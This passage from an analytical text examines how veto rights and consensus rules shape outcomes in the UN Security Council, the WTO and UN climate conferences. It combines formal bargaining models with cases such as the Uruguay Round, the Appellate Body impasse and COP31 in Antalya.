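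The index also leaves out everything that affected the result in the agenda-setter model, including what a member loses by blocking and who has the right to write the text. The proposer and the veto holder each score 0.5 because each needs the other's agreement, yet the result in the table ranges from 2 to 10. The index omits outside options too, so a government that could easily make its trade deals elsewhere scores the same as one that depends entirely on the WTO.

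### Why governments accept such rules

A government that joins a body with a consensus rule gains a veto but must also accept every other member's veto. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), an economic analysis of constitutions, explains how someone might choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. Requiring more votes reduces the risk that others will impose a harmful decision. It also makes decisions slower and harder to reach, partly because members whose votes are essential can hold out for concessions. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and of reaching agreement.

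The next table uses invented figures for a body with ten members. A member's expected loss from being outvoted falls by seven units with each additional vote required and reaches zero under unanimity. If a decision requires *k* votes, the cost of deciding is *k*²/2.

| Votes required | Expected loss from being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if the loss from being outvoted doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
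| 6 | 28 | 18 | 46 | 74 |
| 7 | 21 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 66.5 |
| 8 | 14 | 32 | 46 | 60 |
| 9 | 7 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Seven votes is the best threshold at first, but unanimity becomes best if being outvoted does twice as much harm. On this reasoning, governments would insist on a veto over defence and accept majority decisions on routine technical questions.

Unanimity lets a member block harmful decisions, but it also lets any other member keep a bad rule in place by blocking its replacement. A government that expects to need many changes should weigh this risk too. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) describes research on a compromise between majority rule and unanimity, in which members can cast vetoes but a certain number are needed to stop a reform. The research found that a suitable rule of this kind is always efficient. Even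 so, NATO decides by unanimity or consensus, as does the Council of the European Union on most sensitive topics.

Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, suggest why an international organisation might require unanimity. Most international organisations cannot force a government to carry out a decision it voted against. Under unanimity they do not need to, because every member has agreed. Under majority rule, an outvoted government complies only if it would lose more from the collapse of future cooperation than it would gain by defecting now.

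The 2003 working-paper version uses a model in which joint action succeeds only if every member takes part. One example is a customs union that raises its common tariff. If one country keeps the old rate, goods can enter through that country and the increase may have no effect.

Suppose three countries face a series of such decisions. Each action brings every country a benefit of 10. Taking part costs a country 8 if it is in favour and 13 if it is opposed, so it gains 2 or loses 3. On each decision, each country has a 0.8 probability of being in favour, independently of the others.

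- Under unanimity, the countries act only when all three are in favour, which has a probability of 0.512. The average gain per country is 0.512 × 2 = 1.024.
- If two votes are enough, they also act when one country is opposed, which has a probability of 0.384. The average gain per country is then one-third of a unit, or (2 + 2 − 3)/3. This adds 0.128, for a total of 1.152.

Majority rule is therefore better on average, as long as the outvoted country complies. That country could save three units by refusing. In the model, the others respond to a refusal by never cooperating again, so the country loses an expected 1.152 units on every later decision. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next decision relative to the present one. It complies if 3 ≤ 1.152 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which requires *δ* to be at least about 0.72. If *δ* is lower, majority rule breaks down and unanimity is the best rule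 available.

A government that expects to lose office soon has a low *δ*, and so does any member of a body that rarely makes decisions. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rule where governments are stable and decisions are frequent. They also expect it where members have similar preferences, even though unanimity is easier to reach there, because members that usually agree gain more from cooperation and so have more to lose by defecting. On sensitive issues, an outvoted member gains more by refusing to comply. A body may therefore need unanimity for these issues even if it can use majority rule for technical ones, as the European Union does.

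The punishment in this model is severe, and Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that members might renegotiate instead of carrying it out. If the three countries returned to unanimity after a refusal, the country that refused would lose only 0.128 on each later decision. A country would then comply only if *δ* were at least 0.96, so majority rule would be much harder to sustain.

The model fits some bodies better than others. Maggi and Morelli mention that ISO moved from unanimity to majority rule in the 1970s. Because its standards are voluntary, ISO can take votes without having to make the losing side comply. The WTO fits less well. Maggi and Morelli expect bodies governed by unanimity to be smaller than those governed by majority rule, but the WTO, which they classify as a unanimity body, has 166 members. This may be partly because its consensus test is easier to meet than unanimity.

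## Does the threat of a veto matter more than its use?

In the earlier example with one veto holder, the threat of a block lowered the result from 10 to 4. An actual block would have lowered it further, to the existing rule at 0.

In real cases, the same subtraction can separate the effect of threatening a veto from the effect of using it. The effect of the threat is the difference between the text that would have passed without a veto and the text the sponsor puts to a decision. The effect of using the veto is the difference between the sponsor's text and the default outcome. If the sponsor gives up before tabling anything, the threat accounts for the whole difference between the no-veto text and the default outcome, and there is no vote to count.

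The effect of a veto threat is hard to measure because nobody can observe the text that would have passed if no one had a veto. Comparing the first draft with the final text may understate the effect, because a sponsor who expects an objection can leave a demand out from the start.

### Looking for a hidden veto

A hidden veto is a threat to block that leads others to drop or weaken a proposal before a decision. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit Security Council Report, explains why hidden vetoes are hard to document in the UN Security Council. A written record exists only if the sponsor circulates a draft as a Council document, and sponsors usually wait until they can reasonably expect the Council to adopt it. Diplomats often talk about explicit threats afterwards, but implicit ones are harder to establish.

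Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts circulated but never tabled | That a sponsor gave up | The sponsor may have lacked the votes anyway |
| Changes between drafts | Which demands disappeared, and when | Members without a veto may have wanted the same changes |
| Participants' accounts | Who made a threat, and how | Participants may exaggerate or deny it |
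| Outcomes before and after a rule change | Whether results differ when members gain or lose the right to block | Other things change at the same time |

A deletion from a draft can have causes other than a veto threat. In September 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on states not to impede action against genocide and other mass atrocities. Many members wanted it to mention the veto, but some permanent members of the Security Council resisted, and the final text leaves it out. No country has a veto in the Assembly. If the same words had disappeared from a Security Council draft, a researcher might well have attributed the change to a veto threat.

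Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* suggests that a think tank or university should document threats systematically. The record would show whether a draft existed, what it contained, which permanent member made the threat and how, such as in a closed meeting or a private conversation. If participants disagreed about whether there had been a threat, the record would include both accounts. Without such a record, nobody can say how many successful threats there are for each veto cast.

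### The Security Council's record

The permanent members of the UN Security Council used a threat to obtain their veto. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every member of the Council could block a decision. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the major powers wanted to reserve that right for five countries, and several smaller states objected. US Senator Tom Connally told the objectors they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy. The threat was credible because the League had already struggled without the United States.

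By the end of 2025, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to the figures that Security Council Report uses.

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 | Main patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | Many early vetoes against applications to join the UN; 18 on Syria since 2011 |
| United States | 94 | None before 1970; since then, most often to protect Israel's interests |
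| United Kingdom | 30 | None since December 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, all cast together with Russia |
| France | 18 | None since December 1989 |

These figures add up to 318 rather than 320 because the Council did not officially attribute two vetoes cast in private meetings. The 320 vetoes stopped 264 drafts and amendments, since more than one permanent member sometimes vetoes the same text.

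Between 1990 and 2014, permanent members vetoed 30 texts, or 1.2 a year. Between 2015 and 2024 they vetoed 37, or 3.7 a year. The seven vetoed drafts in 2024 were the most since 1986. In 2025 the United States cast two vetoes on the war in Gaza, and Russia cast two on amendments to a US resolution on Ukraine.

Few vetoes can mean that the permanent members agreed or that their veto threats worked. In the 1990s, when relations between them were unusually good, they vetoed only ten drafts, fewer than in any other decade. Yet Security Council Report lists Rwanda, where the genocide took place in 1994, among the cases in which explicit or implicit veto threats prevented meaningful action.

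A permanent member also does not need its veto if a draft lacks the nine votes required to pass. This may help explain why the United States cast no vetoes before 1970, when Western countries had more support in the UN. A more recent example came on 30 October 2026, when Russia proposed a one-year extension of the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. Three members voted in favour, the United States voted against and 11 abstained (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The draft would have failed without the American vote, so that vote does not count as a veto. The result does not show whether any of the 11 would have supported the draft if they had not expected the United States to block it.

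Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) notes that sponsors occasionally put a draft to the vote knowing that a permanent member will veto it, to demonstrate support for an issue and put each member's position on record. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to portray an opponent badly, though it had just cast a veto and had an interest in saying so. Vetoes cast are a poor sample of the disputes in which a veto mattered, because they include some that sponsors deliberately provoked and exclude threats that succeeded.

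### The Strait of Hormuz and Kosovo

A recent dispute provides evidence of both the threat and the use of a veto. In spring 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Bahrain proposed a resolution to protect shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The first draft invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. According to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*, the draft would have let countries use "all necessary means", which in UN language includes military action.

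Russia, China and France opposed authorising force. Bahrain first limited the authorisation in its draft to defensive means and then removed it. According to Security Council Report (2026), Bahrain had the draft ready for a vote on 3 April, but postponed the vote because members still disagreed and then amended the text significantly. The version put to a vote on 7 April would only have "strongly encouraged" countries to coordinate their defensive efforts, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), but Russia and China still vetoed it.

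The sponsors lost more of their first draft to opposition before the vote than to the vetoes. The earlier opposition removed a legal authorisation to use force, while the vetoes blocked an encouragement to do what countries could already do in self-defence. France's opposition also mattered, although France has not cast a veto since 1989 and does not appear in the record of these vetoes.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the threats. The first draft might have fallen short of nine votes even if nobody had a veto, and Bahrain may have asked for more than it expected to get. The concessions were also not enough to prevent the final vetoes. Bahrain may have misjudged what Russia and China would accept, or it may have preferred to make them vote publicly against a mild text.

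In Kosovo in 1999, NATO countries intervened without the Council's authorisation because they expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. The expected vetoes did not prevent the bombing, because NATO was able to act without the Council. They did deny NATO the legal authority that only the Council can give. The hidden veto was therefore only a partial success for Russia, which had opposed the bombing itself.

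### What the veto initiative has changed

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, known as the veto initiative. The Assembly must now hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. Permanent members that cast the veto may speak first but do not have to explain themselves. Security Council Report lists 13 of these debates up to the end of 2025, and the members that cast the veto chose to speak in all of them.

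In the bargaining model, public criticism makes blocking less attractive, so a veto holder should accept more. There is little sign of this so far. Vetoed drafts peaked at seven in 2024, after the initiative had started, and Security Council Report concludes that the initiative has not curtailed the use of the veto. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the debates, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza also gave the permanent members more to disagree about.

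The initiative could increase the number of vetoes. A veto now leads to a debate among all 193 UN members, which gives sponsors a reason to force a vote they expect to lose. Permanent members have a reason to make their threats in private, because no debate follows if the sponsor withdraws the draft. The initiative may therefore have made hidden vetoes more attractive relative to open ones, but nobody can test this without a record of threats.

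The Assembly's debates do produce explanations. China and Russia vetoed a US-backed draft on the panel of experts on Iran sanctions in September 2026, and the Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that China blamed the deadlock on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and on American strikes during negotiations. European Union representatives argued that the panel was still necessary. The Assembly could not overturn the veto, and its president said the initiative was no substitute for effective action by the Council.

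Two voluntary pledges to limit use of the veto have wide support, but not from China, Russia or the United States, which have cast every attributed veto since 1990. A code of conduct commits countries not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end mass atrocities. It has been signed by 130 UN members, including two permanent members, France and the United Kingdom. A French and Mexican proposal for permanent members to suspend the veto in such cases has 107 supporters, of which France is the only permanent member.

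Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but members have largely stopped observing this rule. They complied eight times between 1946 and 1951, while one scholar found 16 failures to do so between 1952 and 1990. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute". If the permanent members accepted the rule, those that were parties to a dispute could no longer veto these decisions or credibly threaten to. The rule would not affect decisions on sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

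### Trade disputes before and after 1995

Governments gave up a right to block rulings in trade disputes, so the periods with and without it can be compared, which is not possible for the Security Council. Under GATT, the WTO's predecessor, a panel decided whether one country had broken its obligations to another, and its report then needed the consensus of the member governments to be adopted. Those governments included the parties to the dispute, so the losing side could block the ruling against it (Picciotto 2005, *The WTO's Appellate Body*).

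In 1995, the WTO replaced this with reverse consensus. Its Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts a report unless there is a consensus against adoption. The winning side would have to join that consensus, so adoption became practically automatic.

Reverse consensus also applies to the creation of panels, after a first objection. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on additional American duties. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, the United States can block the panel only if every other member, including Brazil, agrees.

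An invented example shows why a right to block rulings can affect disputes in which nobody uses it. Suppose a government has a 0.7 probability of losing a case. If members adopt the ruling against it, complying or facing trade sanctions will cause it 6 units of harm. If it can block the ruling, doing so will cause it only 2 units of harm, by damaging its relations with other governments.

- Under reverse consensus, its expected loss is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so it would give up to 4.2 to settle the case early.
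- With a right to block, its expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so it would give no more than 1.4.

If both sides settle before the panel reports, no block occurs under either rule. But the most the complaining government can get is 2.8 lower when the other side could block.

The right to block also affects which disputes governments bring. If bringing a case costs 2, the complainant cannot gain from it under the GATT rule, because the other side would offer less than 2. Under reverse consensus, the same case could be worth bringing. Settlement and compliance rates from before and after 1995 would therefore cover different sets of cases. GATT could have had few blocks and a respectable compliance rate partly because governments never brought the hardest cases.

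Several other changes took place in 1995. Picciotto describes how the WTO agreements extended to matters such as product safety, intellectual property and aid to industry. Losing governments could now appeal to the Appellate Body, and members that ignored a ruling faced trade sanctions. Each change could have affected how many governments complained, settled or complied, even if the rule for adopting reports had stayed the same.

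### Appeals into the void

Since December 2019, governments that lose WTO disputes have had something close to their old right to block. The Appellate Body can no longer hear cases, but a government can still appeal to it, and members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Trade officials call this an "appeal into the void". In Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the head of the WTO's legal affairs division puts the number of such appeals at 25.

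This second change is in one respect a better test, because the WTO's agreements stayed largely the same. The evidence suggests that a right to block is valuable but governments do not always use it. Many losing governments have chosen not to appeal so that their disputes could move to implementation. Over the year before September 2026, the WTO recorded four appeals into the void and three settlement agreements. The settlements may reflect what each side expected to happen after an appeal, but the totals are not enough to show this.

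Governments also bring fewer cases. They started 276 disputes in the WTO's first eight years, according to Picciotto, or about 35 a year. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working, or about eight a year. We would expect this drop from the example if complaints are now worth less. But governments were already filing far fewer cases in most years before 2019 than in the late 1990s, so the Appellate Body's paralysis cannot explain the whole decline.

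The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says the system still functions because members use panels, committees and bilateral talks. Some disputing governments can also use an interim appeal arrangement. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a partial right to block, which some governments have agreed not to use against one another.

### The Appellate Body appointments

The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and this is the strongest evidence that actually using a veto matters. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and its members serve four-year terms, renewable once. Three members hear each appeal. By December 2019, unfilled vacancies had left fewer than three members, too few to hear new appeals.

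On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start selecting new judges. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), this was the 102nd time the group had made the proposal, and the United States again refused. The United States complains that the tribunal created rights and obligations the members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

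The number 102 measures persistence more than effect. The tribunal stopped hearing appeals once, and later refusals have kept it from resuming. A member that wants a seat to stay empty must object every time the proposal comes up, so the count depends largely on how often the others propose filling it. The Security Council's figures omit successful threats, and these figures count one continuing dispute more than a hundred times.

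A threat alone could not have achieved as much here, because the other members were not willing to change the tribunal enough to satisfy the United States. Bahrain could weaken its Hormuz draft one phrase at a time, but an appointment cannot be partly made. Members could meet the American complaint only by changing how the tribunal works, and they have not agreed on a reform.

The block may still have some value as a threat. Members are discussing dispute settlement reform, and one session in October 2026 covered making panel reports final. That could reduce appeals, which might suit a government that objects to how the appeal tribunal interpreted the agreements. The 132 members argue that the tribunal should operate while these talks continue. The United States refuses, and would lose much of its leverage if it agreed.

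### When a mandate expires

A block has the most direct effect when an arrangement ends unless members renew it. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streaming. They failed to reach consensus on renewing this commitment at their ministerial conference in Cameroon, and it lapsed on 30 March 2026. Members could then impose duties without winning support for a new rule, although by May 60 of them had agreed not to charge each other these duties.

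The Iran sanctions panel raised the same problem. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that 11 members voted for the extension, two abstained, and China and Russia voted against. In 2024, Russia had ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. Those sanctions remained because they had no expiry date, whereas the panel needed regular renewal. If the Council had set up the panel without an end date, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member to close it.

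A member that vetoes a proposal may also dislike the default outcome, as the Western Sahara mission shows. A United States draft proposed closing the mission on 30 April 2027 and replacing it with a political one, and described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible basis for a solution. Russia, which favours a referendum that includes independence as an option, vetoed the draft and then failed to get the existing mission extended.

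The mandate expired on 31 October 2026, six months earlier than it would have under the American draft. Russia had wanted the mission to continue for a year, so on this point it did worse by blocking the draft. It evidently accepted that to keep the Council from endorsing the Moroccan position. The United States lost less when the mission ended, since it had wanted to replace it. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* cites local reports that a small UN team began closing down the mission on 1 November.

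Even when a measure is due to expire, the threat of a veto can matter more than its use. If other members badly need to renew the measure, they may offer large concessions, and the veto holder then has no reason to block. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft to renew cross-border aid to Syria. The Security Council soon reauthorised the aid under a different text, so the veto mattered mainly because it led to another offer.

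The threat of a veto therefore matters more than its use when there is a text that the sponsor and every veto holder prefer to the default outcome, even if they find that text only after a block. Such a text is more likely to exist in negotiations over new rules, which sponsors can usually weaken until nobody objects. If there is no such text, a block matters most when the default outcome is a lapse, as it is for a tribunal that needs judges or a mission that needs a mandate.

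## Why does an equal right to block give members unequal power?

In the WTO, a formal objection from Fiji has the same legal effect as one from the United States. But objecting can be much riskier for a small member, because a larger member may threaten to withdraw market access, a loan or aid that the small member depends on. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* points out that members are therefore not equally able to maintain a veto.

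### Invisible weighting

*In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002), Richard Steinberg's study of bargaining in GATT and the WTO, distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus. In law-based bargaining, members respect each other's right to object, so a text passes only if it leaves nobody worse off, and the gains are roughly even. In power-based bargaining, Steinberg argues, power invisibly weights the process, because large members use means outside the rules, such as threatening to close their markets, until the others stop objecting. The members still reach consensus, but the result favours the large ones and may leave others worse off than before.

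Steinberg finds that GATT and WTO members have launched negotiating rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. Only the close of a round creates binding obligations, so a government could help to start a round as an equal and later find that refusing the result would do it too much harm.

Market size matters because GATT members opened their markets in exchange for access to other members' markets. A government with a large market had more to offer and more to withhold. Steinberg calculates in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009) that the United States accounted for about 65 per cent of GATT members' combined GDP in the early years. By 1973 the US share had fallen below 40 per cent, and the share of the European Community (EC), the European Union's predecessor, had passed 20 per cent.

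Washington and Brussels then began to consult each other regularly, often with Canada and Japan, as a group called the Quad. They frequently presented the Quad's decisions to the other members as already settled. Every member could still object, but the Quad had written the text, and the agenda-setter model suggests that writing the text is a large advantage.

Objectors could also lose their allies. If several countries oppose a proposal, a large member can offer one of them a better deal on another issue in return for dropping its objection. With fewer allies, the remaining objectors may be easier to win over or pressure.

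Steinberg argues that powerful members keep the consensus rule, even though it lets any member block them, because it gives them useful information. They learn from objections what other governments will accept, and can use this when they set the agenda. The rule also allows what he calls "organized hypocrisy", in which all members uphold the principle that states are equal while the outcomes reflect their unequal power.

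### How the Uruguay Round closed

Steinberg's main case is the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. The United States and the EC wanted every member to accept new rules on services, intellectual property and investment. Many developing countries refused. Beder notes in *Uruguay Round Negotiations* that corporations based in rich countries held about 96 per cent of all patents, so poor countries expected stronger patent rules to cost them money.

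These countries could refuse and still do well because of GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a member to give all other members the best tariff treatment it gives to any of them. When the United States and the EC cut tariffs for each other, developing countries received the same cuts, even if they kept their own tariffs high.

The United States and the EC planned to withdraw from the existing agreement, GATT 1947, and sign GATT 1994, which had the same substance but was legally a new treaty. Withdrawing would end their most-favoured-nation obligations to all other members. They would offer new ones only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements, including those that developing countries had rejected. Any country that refused risked losing its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

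US officials called the plan "the power play". In a passage that Beder quotes, Steinberg writes that US negotiators began building support for it within their government in late spring 1990, and that EC negotiators agreed to back it after a presentation in October. In his 2009 article, he dates the joint decision to 1991.

An example with invented numbers shows how the plan affected the right to block. Suppose a developing country loses 2 under the old GATT, 5 under the new package and 8 if it stays in a GATT that the two large members have left. As long as the old GATT is the default outcome, the country blocks the package. Once the two large members can leave, blocking leads to a loss of 8, so the country accepts the package. It still has the same right to object, but it ends up three units worse off than before the negotiations.

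The large members could leave the old GATT without consensus. Their threat to do so was credible if they would have been better off in a smaller organisation than by staying, which is plausible because they would have kept access to each other's markets.

Control over the drafts added to the pressure. A senior US trade official told the researchers Braithwaite and Drahos that countries needed consensus support to change the text, so "only us and possibly the EU could do it". Consensus usually protects the existing rule, but here it protected the draft, so a developing country that wanted different wording had to win over the members with the most influence on the text.

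Developing countries may also have accepted the package because it offered them better access to markets for textiles, clothing and farm products. If these gains had reduced the loss in the example to less than 2, the country would have signed without any threat. We cannot tell from the final agreement how many governments were in this position. But the United States and the EC would have had little reason to plan a withdrawal if they had expected everyone to accept. Beder writes as a critic of corporate influence on government, but Goldstein and Sykes (2025) give a similar account in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, in which other countries had to follow or lose the benefits of GATT.

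### Why it would be harder to repeat

According to Steinberg, developing countries have since learned to resist being divided. They bundle issues by supporting one another's demands on several subjects at once, so a concession on one subject is less likely to make a country leave the coalition. They have not been able to impose their own proposals, but they repeatedly vetoed American and European ones in the Doha Round, the negotiations that followed the Uruguay Round. By 2009 trade officials in Geneva used "the Quad" to mean Brazil, India, the EC and the United States.

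The United States and the EC also weakened their own threat by signing trade agreements with individual countries. By 2009 the EC had agreements covering about 40 countries and was negotiating with 73 more, while the United States had agreements with 15. Steinberg says each agreement contains its own most-favoured-nation promise, so these partners would keep their market access even if the United States and the EC left the WTO. If such an agreement reduced the loss from exclusion in the example from 8 to 4, the country would reject the package.

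This protection depends on large members keeping their promises. Goldstein and Sykes describe how the United States has since ignored its tariff commitments and the most-favoured-nation rule. A partner of such a government has less reason to rely on a separate trade agreement.

Goldstein and Sykes also show that consensus can frustrate the largest members. New rules on China's industrial policy, for example, would need the agreement of China and its political allies. The United States could not get such rules through the WTO, so it acted unilaterally. It has more power than most members even when it loses a negotiation, because it can act alone if the WTO does nothing.

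### India against 131 members

The dispute over the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement shows that one member can still hold out against most of the organisation. The agreement is meant to make investment rules more transparent and administrative procedures simpler. It would bind only the members that join, but its supporters want to bring it into the WTO through Annex 4, which requires consensus.

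China and other countries first proposed a WTO agreement on investment facilitation in 2017. By the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, South Africa and Türkiye had withdrawn their objections, and India alone blocked the agreement. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal give this account in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, a guest post on St. Martin News Network, and count 131 members in favour, 94 of them developing countries. That is 79 per cent of the membership, enough for a three-fourths vote if the WTO's treaty allowed one on this question.

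Sauvant and Aggarwal stress that the agreement is modest. It does not cover market access or investment protection, and it does not let investors sue governments. India has already adopted similar reforms at home.

India objects mainly to the precedent. Nandi reported before the conference, in *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum*, that India supports easier investment in developing countries but considers the WTO the wrong forum. India also believes that agreements among only some members would dilute the WTO's multilateral character. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a Delhi think tank, described the fear behind this position as one of a two-tier organisation dominated by large economies, in which subjects such as farm subsidies could be sidelined. A small agreement that binds only volunteers could therefore matter a good deal to India if many others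 were added to Annex 4 after it.

India could also hold out alone. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said it had shown "the courage to stand alone", according to Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework* (2026). India has a large market, and the agreement's supporters had no threat comparable to the one used to close the Uruguay Round, because they could hardly leave the WTO together over an agreement about administrative procedures. South Africa and Türkiye may have given way because they were more exposed to pressure, which would fit Steinberg's account. They may also have decided that the issue no longer justified a block.

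More members may share India's objection in principle than the count suggests. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) observes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group has nothing positive to say about agreements among part of the membership, although two-thirds of the group's members are in the investment agreement. In September 2026 India proposed guardrails for such agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) says nobody will know for a long time whether India's resistance is softening. The guardrails could lead to India's consent, or they could set conditions that few agreements would meet.

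### Yaoundé and the reform talks

Ministers met in Yaoundé from 26 to 30 March 2026, hoping at least to agree on a plan for reforming the WTO. They did not reach agreement on any of the main issues.

| Issue | Main disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | The United States wanted a permanent ban; Brazil wanted a short extension of the existing one | The ban lapsed |
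| Complaints about measures that break no rule but reduce another member's expected benefits | The United States wanted to allow them; India and several other developing countries wanted to keep the ban on them | No decision, so the ban was due to lapse |
| Investment facilitation | India opposed adding the agreement to Annex 4 | Not added |
| Agriculture | Members could not agree on a programme of negotiations | No decision |
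| WTO reform | A limited deal depended on settling the electronic transmissions issue | Talks moved to Geneva |

On electronic transmissions, Brazil first offered a two-year extension. Diplomats drafted a compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer, which would have lasted until 2031. Brazil later proposed four years with a review halfway through, but this did not win enough support either. Africanews' *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (2026) reported that, according to diplomats who spoke to AFP, Brazil had blocked the text in protest at the lack of progress on agriculture. Brazil had linked the two issues to gain leverage on agriculture, which it cared about most.

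*WTO suffers fresh blow as reform push hits a wall*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a US official who described the result as "Brazil and Turkey v 164 members". A diplomat said the US trade representative had made delegates uncomfortable by suggesting that there would be consequences without a long extension. Steinberg describes both methods, isolating an objector and warning of consequences, but this time they did not end the objection.

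The official's count also leaves out the United States' part in the failure. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) attributes the deadlock to the United States, which would not accept a limited extension. Brazil and the United States each refused a text that the other would have accepted, so both blocked agreement under the consensus rule.

Neither had an urgent reason to give way. The lapse did not itself impose any duties. Members had let the ban lapse once before, in 1999, and reinstated it two years later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). The United States also stood to gain from the expiry of the other ban, on complaints about measures that break no rule.

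Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told Reuters that Brazil's tactic had failed because the United States was no longer so invested in the organisation. He said it would once have made the concession out of a sense of responsibility for the system. If Rockwell is right, a member that cares less about the WTO is harder to pressure with a block, which gives it an advantage even though every member has the same right to block.

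Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that, after the conference, members still broadly agree on preserving consensus but disagree on most of the details of reform. In October they discussed papers from China, India and the United Kingdom. The WTO (2026) summarised these papers as dealing with agreements among part of the membership and flexibility for members with different capacities. At a session on 23 October, members were still discussing how to organise the talks.

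Trade β Blog quotes one expert who found the October reports from the ambassadors coordinating the talks "soul destroying". Members had scheduled more meetings for the week of 9 November and for 16 November, and a session on 9 December to review progress. In the blog's assessment, members were keeping the talks going until politics allowed real progress.

### When the chair decides who counts

Unlike the WTO, the UN climate convention does not define consensus, which gives the chair a much larger role. Its nearly 200 parties have never adopted draft rule 42 of their rules of procedure, which would set their voting procedure. The draft rule's competing options include a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if efforts to reach consensus fail. The parties can adopt the rule only by consensus, so opponents of voting can block it. At each annual conference, known as a COP, the parties apply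 all the draft rules except this one.

The parties therefore decide by consensus, except on a few matters for which the convention provides a vote. The conference president looks for objections, judges whether there is consensus and brings down the gavel. Presidents have dealt with objections in different ways.

| Conference | Who objected at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A handful of developing countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan | The conference only took note of the Copenhagen Accord |
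| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president declared the Cancún Agreements adopted |
| Antalya, 2026 | The EU, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others | The president declared that there was no consensus |

At Cancún, Bolivia argued that the agreements demanded far too little of the countries responsible for most emissions. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one country could not veto what all the others wanted. She recorded Bolivia's objection and adopted the texts. Bolivia protested, but no other country joined it and the decisions stood. In a WTO meeting, the same objection would have blocked them.

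COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended differently. The presidency proposed two cover decisions, the conference's overall political statements, under the name Antalya Pact. Ireland's climate minister objected for the EU because they did not mention fossil fuels. Panama complained that the text repeated existing commitments and overemphasised carbon capture. The Hindustan Times reported that the president, Murat Kurum, then told the hall, "We recognise that there is no consensus on this document."

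The most obvious difference between Cancún and Antalya is the number of objectors. Bolivia was alone, while the EU spoke for 27 countries and had others on its side. It also mattered which countries objected. The Cancún Agreements could work without Bolivia, but the Antalya draft recalled the duty of developed countries to provide climate finance, and the EU and the United Kingdom are among those countries. If Kurum had declared the text adopted, it would have been a political statement that some of the governments expected to pay for it had just rejected.

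Bolivia and the EU both maintained their objections to the end, so resolve does not distinguish them. It does help to explain why other complaints at Antalya did not have the same effect. India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, criticised the draft's treatment of equity and historical responsibility. The group includes large countries, but it said it was prepared to move forward, so Kurum could have adopted the text despite its reservations.

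At Copenhagen, a few governments with little economic power stopped the conference from adopting an accord that the largest emitters supported. A small group of leaders had drafted the accord, and the objectors complained that they had been left out. Mexico took more care to consult everyone before Cancún, which made it easier for Espinosa to overrule the last objector. A president's willingness to overrule objections can therefore depend on how the negotiations were run, as well as on how many members still object and how powerful they are.

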